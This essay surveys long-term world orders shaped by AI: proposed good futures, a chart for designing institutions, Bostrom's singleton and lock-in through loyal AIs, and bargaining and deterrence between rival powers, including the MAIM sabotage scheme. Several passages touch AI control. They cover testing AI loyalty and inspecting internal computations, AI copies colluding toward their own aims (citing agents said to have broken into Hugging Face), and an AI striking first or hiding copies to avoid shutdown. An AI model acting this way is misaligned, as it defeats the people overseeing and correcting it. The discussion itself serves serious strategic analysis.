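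Whether an arrangement lasts depends more on its permeability than on its origin. A market that began unplanned and was regulated later could end up with the same rules and the same incentives for agents as one designed from the start.

### Visions of a good future

A forum survey from 2026 covers only futures that somebody has proposed as desirable, and sorts them into five clusters:

- **Abundance and bargaining.** AI creates so much wealth, and makes agreements so cheap to reach, that cooperation pays better than conflict.
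- **Liberal pluralism.** Communities live by different values, nobody may impose one set on everyone, and members have an exit right, an enforceable freedom to leave and join or found another community.
- **Waypoints.** Society avoids irreversible choices until it understands better what would be good.
- **Cosmic bargains.** Humans accept a limited share of the universe, and far more powerful AIs let them live well within it.
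- **Preference extrapolation.** AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

The clusters overlap, and the survey presents them as ideas that can be combined. Abundance might explain why people would cooperate, while pluralism concerns the rules they should live under, so one society could have both. A period of waiting and reflection could end in a cosmic bargain. But some combinations conflict. If one central AI works out what humanity wants and acts on it, it has authority that liberal pluralists would deny to anyone.

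The survey finds that most of these visions don't explain how the transition would happen. Great wealth may make fighting pointless once it arrives, but before then a country or company might hope to gain lasting control by moving first, and its rivals might rush to stop it. Hare hunters in the stag hunt face the same difficulty. Waypoints also require somebody to stop others from making irreversible choices, and a rule strong enough to do that may itself be very hard to change.

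### Institutions as a design space

Gurney and Morstatter start from single institutions instead of whole societies. They describe each one by answering a fixed set of questions about it, and treat all possible sets of answers as a space to explore. Their provisional chart has nine coordinates and an external interface, which records how the institution connects to others. Few of the coordinates are numbers. One may be a list of roles and another a set of deadlines, so the chart is more like a detailed form than a map with measurable distances.

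The table below uses the chart to compare three ways Ana might pass on a bicycle. She could give it to Ben, sell it to him for $200, or hold a sealed-bid auction in which Ben and Carla bid.

| Coordinate | Question | Gift | Sale | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Which roles exist? | Giver, receiver | Seller, buyer | Seller, bidders, auctioneer |
| Occupancy | Who fills them, and when? | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben | Ana sells; Ben and Carla bid; one of them then becomes the buyer |
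| Rights and duties | Who owes what to whom? | Ben owes nothing | Ben owes $200 and Ana owes the bicycle | The winner owes the amount bid |
| Allocation | What decides who gets it? | Ana's choice | An agreement | The highest bid |
| Information | Who learns what, and does it bind anyone? | Ben hears the offer | Both know the price | Bids are secret but binding |
| Time | What order and deadlines apply? | Offer, then acceptance | Payment on delivery | Bidding closes on Friday |
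| State | Which facts persist? | Ben's ownership | Ownership and any unpaid debt | Ownership and any unpaid debt |
| Process | Who can start, block or complete a step? | Ana offers; Ben can refuse | Either can refuse before they agree | Ana opens the auction; the auctioneer declares the winner |
| Value | What is the unit of account? | None | Dollars | Dollars |
| External interface | Which other institutions matter? | Property law | Property and contract law | Property, contract and auction law |

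A few changes turn one column into another. If Ana requires a tent from Ben in return for the bicycle, the duties change and the gift becomes barter. If Ben pays in money instead, the exchange gains a common unit of value and becomes a sale. If a rule that the highest bid wins replaces their private agreement, the sale becomes an auction. If the bidders call out their offers, the rule stays the same but the information changes, because everyone hears the competing bids.

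Each familiar name, such as "auction", covers a region of the chart. Gurney and Morstatter define each family of institutions by what every member must have, what no member may have and what can vary. These regions can overlap. Ana's auction is also a sale, because the winner pays money for the bicycle. Overlap does no harm here, because the coordinates already record how any two institutions differ, but it would count against a list of scenarios.

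Gurney and Morstatter count an institution as economic if separate parties exchange claims on condition that each gives something, or if it settles debts through binding accounts in a common unit. Ana's sale meets the first condition, but her gift meets neither. They leave cases like the gift unresolved because the two conditions are meant to pick out clear examples and may miss others.

The chart can express parts of the larger schemes too. A singleton, for instance, would be an institution that can override all others and that none can override. But the chart leaves out the agents' abilities and goals, which Gurney and Morstatter treat separately. A written rule letting one council overrule everyone does not create a singleton if some member has an army the council cannot stop.

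One way to find novel institutions is to try new combinations of answers to the chart's existing questions. An arrangement in the copying simulation, in which copies share a duty to do a task, may be an example, since a limited search of contract and company law found no complete counterpart.

Some institutions may instead depend on a distinction that the chart cannot record, in which case the chart needs a new coordinate. Suppose Ana's AI agent promises the bicycle to Ben and later merges part of its memory with another agent's. There may no longer be a yes-or-no answer to whether a given agent has the duty, and the chart might need to record degrees of succession. Gurney and Morstatter don't settle how to treat merged agents. They would report results under both the old and the new chart, so that nobody could change the coordinates unnoticed.

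One objection is that the search may find little, because almost any group of agents might arrive at the institutions humans have, for reasons that don't depend on human limitations. Scarcity, rival goals and hidden information are not unique to humans, and auctions are a sensible response to all three. Gurney and Morstatter accept that this may be so and answer that a careful search would show it. If workable institutions for AI agents kept turning out to be familiar ones, that would be the first evidence of convergence based on examining alternatives rather than on a lack of them.

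The answer may well differ between institutions. Gurney and Morstatter cite the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's 1998 result that a sufficiently complete memory can replace money. If everyone could check who had given what to whom, nobody would need cash to prove a past contribution. Agents with reliable shared records might therefore stop using money but still need some way to allocate scarce computing time.

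Researchers would have to design the search so that it doesn't find human institutions merely because it started from them. Gurney and Morstatter drew their coordinates from institutions that people have already named and studied, and suggest using today's AI agents as test subjects. Language-model agents have learned about auctions and wages from human writing and might simply reproduce them. Convergence would be more convincing if the agents had learned to deal with one another without human examples.

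## A single authority at the top

A singleton has the simplest structure of all the orders in these classifications, because one agency has the final say. Bostrom requires that agency to be able both to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. It doesn't have to use these powers, so an agency that could tax the whole world but chooses not to still qualifies.

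### Five hard cases

A democratic world republic is a singleton if no province or army could break away from it or overthrow it. Voters could still replace the government at every election, and citizens could pursue as many different aims as they do in a liberal democracy today. A world dictatorship is also a singleton, but if a council of generals could remove the dictator at any time, the agency at the top is the council, not the dictator.

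A superintelligent AI could be a singleton without most people noticing. It might stop anyone from building a weapon that could end civilisation, but leave all other decisions to humans. Tegmark's Protector God, which hides from the people it helps, would be a singleton of this kind.

The remaining two cases have no ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Suppose an agent who follows it gives up 2 units of benefit a year and receives favours worth 10 units if everyone else follows it, and proportionally less if fewer do. An agent then gains by joining once more than a fifth of all agents follow the code, so the code tends to spread to everyone above that share and die out below it. Bostrom would count a universal code as a singleton only if it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour towards some goal, and a rule against lying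 would not be detailed enough.

Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced individuals and cultures have come to hold basically the same values. This is the weakest of the five cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that copies of a single human brain could still come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. Shared values could make many agents act as one only if those values concerned how the whole world should go, and even then the agents might disagree about how to achieve it.

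A world government is only one kind of singleton, and even a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Because the concept is so broad, evidence about one kind may not carry over to another. We can learn something about world governments from the history of states, but very little about hidden AIs or moral codes.

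### Why a singleton might form

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and in 2005 he thought this more likely than not. Support for the hypothesis comes from the long growth of political units, the possibility of a decisive technological lead, and the demand for global coordination. Any of these alone could produce a singleton, so a flaw in one argument does not refute the hypothesis.

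Political units have been getting fewer and larger for thousands of years. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about half a million independent units existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and counted 193 in 2005. If the rate of decline was steady, the number halved about every 310 years, and at that rate it would reach one around the year 4350.

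Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, use an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. It equals one divided by the sum of the states' squared shares, so a world with one state holding half the land and two holding a quarter each has 2.7 effective states. If the trend of the past 5,000 years continued, this number would fall to one around the year 3700 for shares of land, and around 5000 for shares of population. They warn that projections are not predictions, and that a single century has often changed the outlook completely.

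The recent trend, however, is toward more independent states. Their number has nearly tripled since the Second World War, according to E-International Relations' *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*. Carneiro's explanation of the long trend also suggests a limit to it. In the Amazon forest, defeated villages could move away and stay independent, but in the coastal valleys of Peru, desert, mountains and sea blocked their escape. They had to submit, and the victors built chiefdoms and later states. Defeated groups anywhere on Earth now face much the same problem, but cheap travel to other star systems would let them move away again.

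Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, doubt that a world state would last. They argue that states grew because they had to fight outsiders. Of the 65 empires before 1800 that covered more than a million square kilometres, over 90 per cent lay in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi, where farmers and nomads were often at war. A world state would have no outsiders to fight, so they expect it to split quickly. Their argument concerns humans, who may need a common enemy before they cooperate on a large scale. They allow that a breakthrough could give cooperation another basis, and AI officials and soldiers might be such a breakthrough if they can cooperate without a common enemy.

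The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further than Bostrom, arguing that a world state is inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little except death is beyond human choice.

### How much of a lead is enough

A technological lead could produce a singleton much sooner. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises the argument from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a gap would matter little if AI progressed slowly. If progress were very fast, the leader might reach superintelligence while its nearest rival was still far behind, and could then keep that rival from catching up.

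In a reply within Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread. A small group that keeps an invention to itself will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it usually gains more by selling it. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The necessary increase shrinks as projects grow, to a hundredfold for a company spending $100 billion. One commenter objected that a project could dominate the world by defeating its armies, without overtaking its economy. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that others would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take theirs.

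*Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AI might concentrate power, describes several other constraints that could slow a leader. The leader may profit most by renting out its AI, which customers can then use to build their own. Its secrets may leak. Extra intelligence may not be worth its cost until the economy has grown. Other agents may also join forces to punish anyone who seizes resources. These constraints might not stop a leader that quit renting out its AI and used all of it for self-improvement, if each improvement made the next one easier.

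The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. According to Millidge, a lead is decisive only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than its closest rival needs to reach the leader's current level. If the rival follows the same path with a delay of L, and capability doubles every D, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

| Doubling time | Advantage with a three-month lead | Advantage with a one-year lead |
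|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | about 90 times | 67 million times |
| One month | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 16 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 4 times |

A leader that is three months ahead and doubles its capability every two weeks is six and a half doublings ahead of its rival, which makes it about 90 times as capable. With a doubling time of six months, it would be only 1.4 times as capable, which is unlikely to be enough to take over the world. Even a 90-fold advantage may be too little, because the leader has to turn its capability into control before the rival reaches the same level. Breaking into the rival's computers might be quick, but winning elections or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take too long.

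These figures assume a constant doubling time. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), progress would speed up as AI improved itself, so even a small lead could become decisive. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a leader three months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival after six months, twice as capable after nine, and about seven times as capable after eleven and a half. No real process could keep accelerating like this for long. Millidge doubts that self-improvement will shorten the doubling time, since training a new model takes months and the supply of chips and electricity grows slowly.

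### Demand for coordination, and the argument from time

States might also create a singleton by agreement. Bostrom expects support for this to grow if problems such as arms races become more pressing and only a singleton can solve them, and he thinks a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars that killed tens of millions of people, but neither came close to having the two powers of a singleton. In an interview printed with the lecture, Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. This objection might be weaker if governments could jointly build an AI that pursued a compromise between their goals and enforced it on all of them.

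*Paths to singleton* also gives an argument that doesn't depend on any particular route. It assumes that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but that a singleton never turns back. If a singleton has a 0.1 per cent chance of forming each year, the chance that one forms is 63 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent over 5,000.

But a multipolar world might become permanent too. Finnveden and colleagues mention that independent groups could spread through space in different directions until global coordination is no longer possible. If the yearly chance of that is 0.3 per cent, and the yearly chance of a singleton forming is 0.1 per cent, the chance that a singleton ever forms falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent. And if singletons can form repeatedly but have a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the world will spend only about 9 per cent of its time under one.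 The argument from time therefore depends on how strong the case is that a singleton would last.

### What one authority could prevent, and what it could ruin

Bostrom favours a singleton, provided it is a good one, mainly because a world of independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems. Arms races are costly even without a war, and a war fought with future weapons could kill everyone. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that rival settlers would burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

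Competition can also favour harmful traits. Suppose one lineage of AI agents (an agent, its copies and their copies) grows by 10 per cent a year. Another starts at the same size but spends a little on art, so it grows by 9 per cent. After a thousand years the first outnumbers the second by about 9,000 to one. A singleton could tax the faster lineage until both grew at the same rate.

The main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, so does all of civilisation. Suppose every society has a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Dividing the world into ten equal societies leaves the expected loss the same, but it cuts the chance of losing everything from one in ten to one in ten billion if the societies fail independently. Supporters of a singleton can answer that the failures would not be independent, because an arms race could destroy all the societies at once.

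Other societies also help a failing one recover. They can overtake it, invade it, take in its people or show it a better way to live. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were richer and happier. A bad singleton would have no such rivals. A good one might keep varied societies within its borders for this reason, but it could also abolish them.

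The outcome depends heavily on who gains control. Forethought expects that anyone able to become world dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic, and notes that a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

### How AI could make such an order last

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain time if a very well-informed observer would consider many outcomes possible before that time and only a much smaller range likely after it. This definition includes cases where rulers could change course but almost certainly won't.

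Past regimes have fallen to invasion, the deaths of their leaders, social changes that followed new technology, and revolt. A singleton has no foreign enemies, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove the other causes. Ending death would not be enough by itself to keep a regime in power. They cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

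A lasting order first needs a durable record of its goals. A written constitution does not cover questions its drafters never considered, but an institution could store a trained AI, or a digital copy of a human mind, and consult it on those questions. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

Digital error correction could keep the stored mind intact. In the simplest method, machines hold several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most copies share. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. These figures hold only if errors are independent, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world, where no single earthquake or meteor could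 damage them all.

The AIs that do the institution's work have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals even if the record is intact. The institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. It could also test the loyalty of working AIs in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations.

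Loyal AIs would replace the soldiers, police and power-station workers whose refusal to obey has brought down past governments. They could also watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year. If prices fell tenfold every decade, the cost would be under $900 after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

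A government could start with much less than this. Forethought calls it "lock-in escape velocity" when leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Whether their rule becomes permanent depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If that risk is 10 per cent in the first stage and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If it stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages and will eventually lose power.

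The same methods could protect a democracy. An institution could make elections permanent and leave everything else for the voters to change.

### Doubts about permanence

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing goals and defending against outside disruption to be solid. They are less sure that AIs would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out every way learning might change an AI's goals. An AI's goals may be mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, and the concepts that define a goal may change meaning as the AI learns.

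Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect this problem to be solved given enough time and effort, partly because a single authority could ban competing AIs and would not have to rush. If it isn't solved, they think rule by AIs with unintended goals is more likely than a return to ordinary human politics.

When AIs supervise other AIs, there is also the problem that majority voting cannot correct a flaw shared by all the copies of a model. The copies might also work together towards aims of their own, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about the control of outsiders is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do damage in a highly centralised world that it could not do in a decentralised one.

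An institution that feared any change in its goals could ban new technology and even new philosophy. A state with rivals would fall behind if it did this, but a singleton would have no rivals to overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth. A stagnant order might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes it uninhabitable, in one or two billion years. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more, and they consider alien civilisations the most likely cause of failure.

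These estimates concern whether such an order is feasible, but someone would still have to want it. Forethought thinks many rulers would, because rulers have often tried to entrench their power and because power makes almost any goal easier to pursue. But Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may choose to build an institution they could not alter if they changed their minds.

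## Several powers with no common ruler

If no singleton forms, the strongest states, companies or AI systems will have to deal with one another without a common ruler. In a balance of power, each is strong enough, alone or with allies, that no rival can expect to conquer it. Under deterrence, a power might lose a war but can threaten to do an attacker more harm than the attack would be worth. Under mutual restraint, the powers agree to limits on what they build and let one another check that the limits are kept. The United States and the Soviet Union used all three during the Cold War, through alliances, nuclear threats and arms treaties.

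### The range of deals that beat fighting

War is destructive, so two sides that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any peaceful share above 50 to war. B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both therefore do better under any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70.

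In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the stake, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the two costs. If machines replaced soldiers and war cost each side only 2, the range would shrink to between 58 and 62. A more valuable prize also narrows the range, because the costs are a smaller share of it. Peace would still be the better choice, but there would be less room for error.

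Fearon considered three reasons why states might miss such a deal: they have private information and reason to misrepresent it, they cannot commit themselves to the deal, or they cannot divide what is at stake.

### Hidden strength

Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent, but B puts its own at 65 per cent. A insists on at least 50 and B on at least 55, which makes 105 when there is only 100 to share. No deal is possible whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100 per cent by more than the combined costs of war.

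The two sides could tell each other how strong they are, but each gains by exaggerating. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise partly because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese had better intelligence and an effective plan. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and revealing the plan could have ruined it.

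AI could make this problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The rival would be unlikely to reveal this, because it would lose its advantage by doing so.

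But AI could also make it easier to check a claim without exposing everything behind it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An inspecting program might report only whether a rival had exceeded an agreed limit and then delete the data it had examined, whereas a human inspector cannot erase their memory. Both sides would first have to trust the program.

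In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps sees most danger in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so she thinks a quick and transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. In Fearon's terms, transparency would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps. Speed would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it could also shift power too quickly for any agreement to survive.

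### A shift of power that leaves no deal

A declining state may attack even if it doesn't think its rival will ever attack. As Fearon explains, it may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

Suppose A and B divide 100 in each of two years. A war in the first year would settle the division of the full 200 and cost each side 20. A would have only a 20 per cent chance of winning, so fighting in the first year is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to B. To prevent a war, A can give B all of the first year's 100, but B also needs about 40 from the second year. By then A will be stronger, and a war over the remaining 100 would cost each side 10.

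| A's chance of winning in year two | Least A will accept in year two | Most B can count on over both years | B's value for fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 170 | 140 | A deal is possible |
| 60% | 50 | 150 | 140 | A deal is possible |
| 80% | 70 | 130 | 140 | B attacks |
| 90% | 80 | 120 | 140 | B attacks |

In the last row, both sides would gain if A could bind itself to leave B 50 in the second year. B would get 150 instead of 140, and A would get 50 instead of the 20 it can expect from the war. But in the second year A can get 80 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe the promise, and the war can happen even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken.

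Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how fast power can shift between two states before the declining one goes to war. In a version of the model where the states are very patient and the declining state makes the offers, that state fights if the other's chance of winning jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent, the limit is 25 percentage points, so a single jump of 60 points leads to war, but three separate rises of 20 points need not.

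AI could produce the single jump by rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a rival would respond with war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, and an attack might not destroy the project. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. In the last row of the table, B would keep the peace if it lost 50 instead of 20 by fighting now, because war would then be worth only 110. But states have sometimes risked nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

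The rising power can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A country with a lead in AI might share computing power in the same way. The danger is that the gift itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Small, adjustable transfers reduce this danger, so computing time, which a state can hand over gradually, is safer to share than a copy of its best model, which gives the rival all of the model's capabilities at once.

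### Stakes that seem indivisible

States may go to war over something they cannot divide, such as a throne or perhaps control of the first superintelligence. Fearon found this explanation for war the least convincing, because states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

Powell showed that a deal is possible even when the prize can't be divided. In the first example, A and B could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from a war. But the deal works only if the loser respects the result, so this is another commitment problem.

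Much of what makes superintelligence valuable can be divided, including income, medicines and computing time, and control could be joint. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, describes the nuclear powers building one AI in a single, closely inspected data centre to serve all their governments. The post includes personal guesses that an attempt at a lasting multipolar order would avoid an existential catastrophe three times in four, and an attempt at sole control only one time in four. The main reason given for the gap, that a secret race leaves little time for safety work, is plausible. A joint project would still need a way to stop one partner from seizing the data centre.

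### The balance between attack and defence

An advantage to striking first can eliminate the bargaining range by itself. Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. A wins 60 per cent of the time if both attack at once, 75 per cent if A strikes first and 45 per cent if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. A needs at least 65 to stay peaceful, but B needs at least 45, which leaves at most 55 for A. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attack at once, but neither can trust the other to keep to it because each would gain more by striking first.

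Repetition doesn't help sustain cooperation between states when one can destroy the other by betraying it, because the folk theorem relies on the victim being able to punish the betrayal later. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back.

Fearon thought that such a large advantage from striking first was rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often aggravates other causes of war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely may deter cautious states from fighting, so improvements in attack do not always make war more likely.

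Some analysts worry that AI will find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences impenetrable. Either could remove a nuclear power's ability to strike back. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon answers that the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, keep systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver a bomb. He also argues that the attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that a government may strike because it believes its deterrent is about to fail, even if it is wrong.

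Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Attack could be easier than defence in biology even while nuclear forces remain secure. Threats of retaliation are little use against a group that nobody can identify, and a treaty among the great powers would not bind it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) says that stopping a cheap device that could destroy humanity might take extreme forms of surveillance and cooperation. The powers would have a common interest in stopping such a device, but the surveillance would give whoever ran it a great deal of control.

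Humans and AI systems could face the gunslingers' problem with each other. Rendall and colleagues write that humans might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Either might then strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. An AI with copies hidden in many places would have less to fear from a surprise attack, like a country with missiles on submarines. But those copies would make it much harder for humans to stop the AI if its goals were dangerous.

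### What it costs to keep a balance

A balance of power requires weaker parties to catch up or join forces before the leader can exploit its lead. Both take time, especially forming alliances. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. If so, weak security at AI companies might help preserve the balance between states, though it would also let criminals steal the models.

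A balance can also be too expensive to maintain. Powell describes how states may go to war to escape the cost of arming. Suppose A and B split 100 a year 60–40, and each has to spend 12 a year on weapons to deter an attack. A keeps 48 and B keeps 28. Now suppose one war would settle the dispute for good and let the winner disarm, but would destroy the equivalent of 10 a year for each side. War would then be worth 50 a year to A and 30 to B, so both would do better to fight. Cheap automated defences would reduce the yearly spending on arms, while an AI race in which each side had to match every advance at once would increase it.

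The model applies in full to companies only if they become too powerful for any state to enforce their contracts and stop them from attacking one another.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when striking first is worthwhile. If a strike involves a certain loss *I* to the attacker, disarms the enemy with probability *π*, and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage *D*, the attacker expects to gain only when the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than about 122 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and more than 9,100 when it has a 10 per cent chance.

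The paper argues that an AGI race has no such brake, because the first country to get an AGI that serves it would dominate the others so completely that they could not retaliate. If the AGI escaped control, the others would suffer too, so holding back would not keep them safe. This conclusion depends on the domination being complete. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the country in second place could still strike back.

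Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme to deter states from racing to build superintelligence. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and they could not trust its promises not to. They would therefore threaten to disable any project that came close, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through physical attacks on data centres. The main trigger would be fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

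The threat has some basis. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the scheme, points out that leading projects need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, that their chips come through fragile supply chains, and that security at most AI companies is lax.

Critics have attacked almost every step:

- **Is the limit clear?** David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argues that states could neither define nor monitor the red lines well enough. AI research might also run away within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.
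- **Can rivals see what is happening?** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project by mistake.
- **Does the threat hurt enough?** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.
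- **Would the threat stay limited?** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that states could harden their projects against hackers and spies. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a runaway would probably take months or years, and that threats can work without exact limits. The United States has never published a precise threshold for a nuclear response to a cyberattack, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create.

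The last point is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation. Suppose one rival project in 50 is a real dash for superintelligence, and spies recognise 90 per cent of the real ones but mistake 5 per cent of the others for real ones. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would usually be sabotaging a harmless project. There is good reason to escalate slowly, because warnings and minor sabotage give the other side time to explain itself, but a fast breakthrough might leave no time for this.

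Rehman's objection is also serious. If a project has a 30 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, and losing it is no worse than never having started, a state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing has other drawbacks, because the state must spend heavily on protection and risks a wider conflict. MAIM may therefore slow a race more reliably than it stops one.

Later proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for the United States to prepare to withstand shocks, whatever course the race takes. Resilience helps in Fearon's model too, because it reduces what an attacker can gain by striking first.

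### Restraint through inspection

The case for restraint is stronger if nobody wants to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in effect a stag hunt in which hunting stag means holding back. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they urge the United States not to provoke a race. Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with a pure stag hunt, because they could talk to each other. If he is right, the remaining difficulties are secret cheating and sudden shifts of power, which talk alone cannot remove.

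Inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same machines. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. The cartel would make military strength easier to judge, but civilian systems capable of dangerous research would remain a problem.

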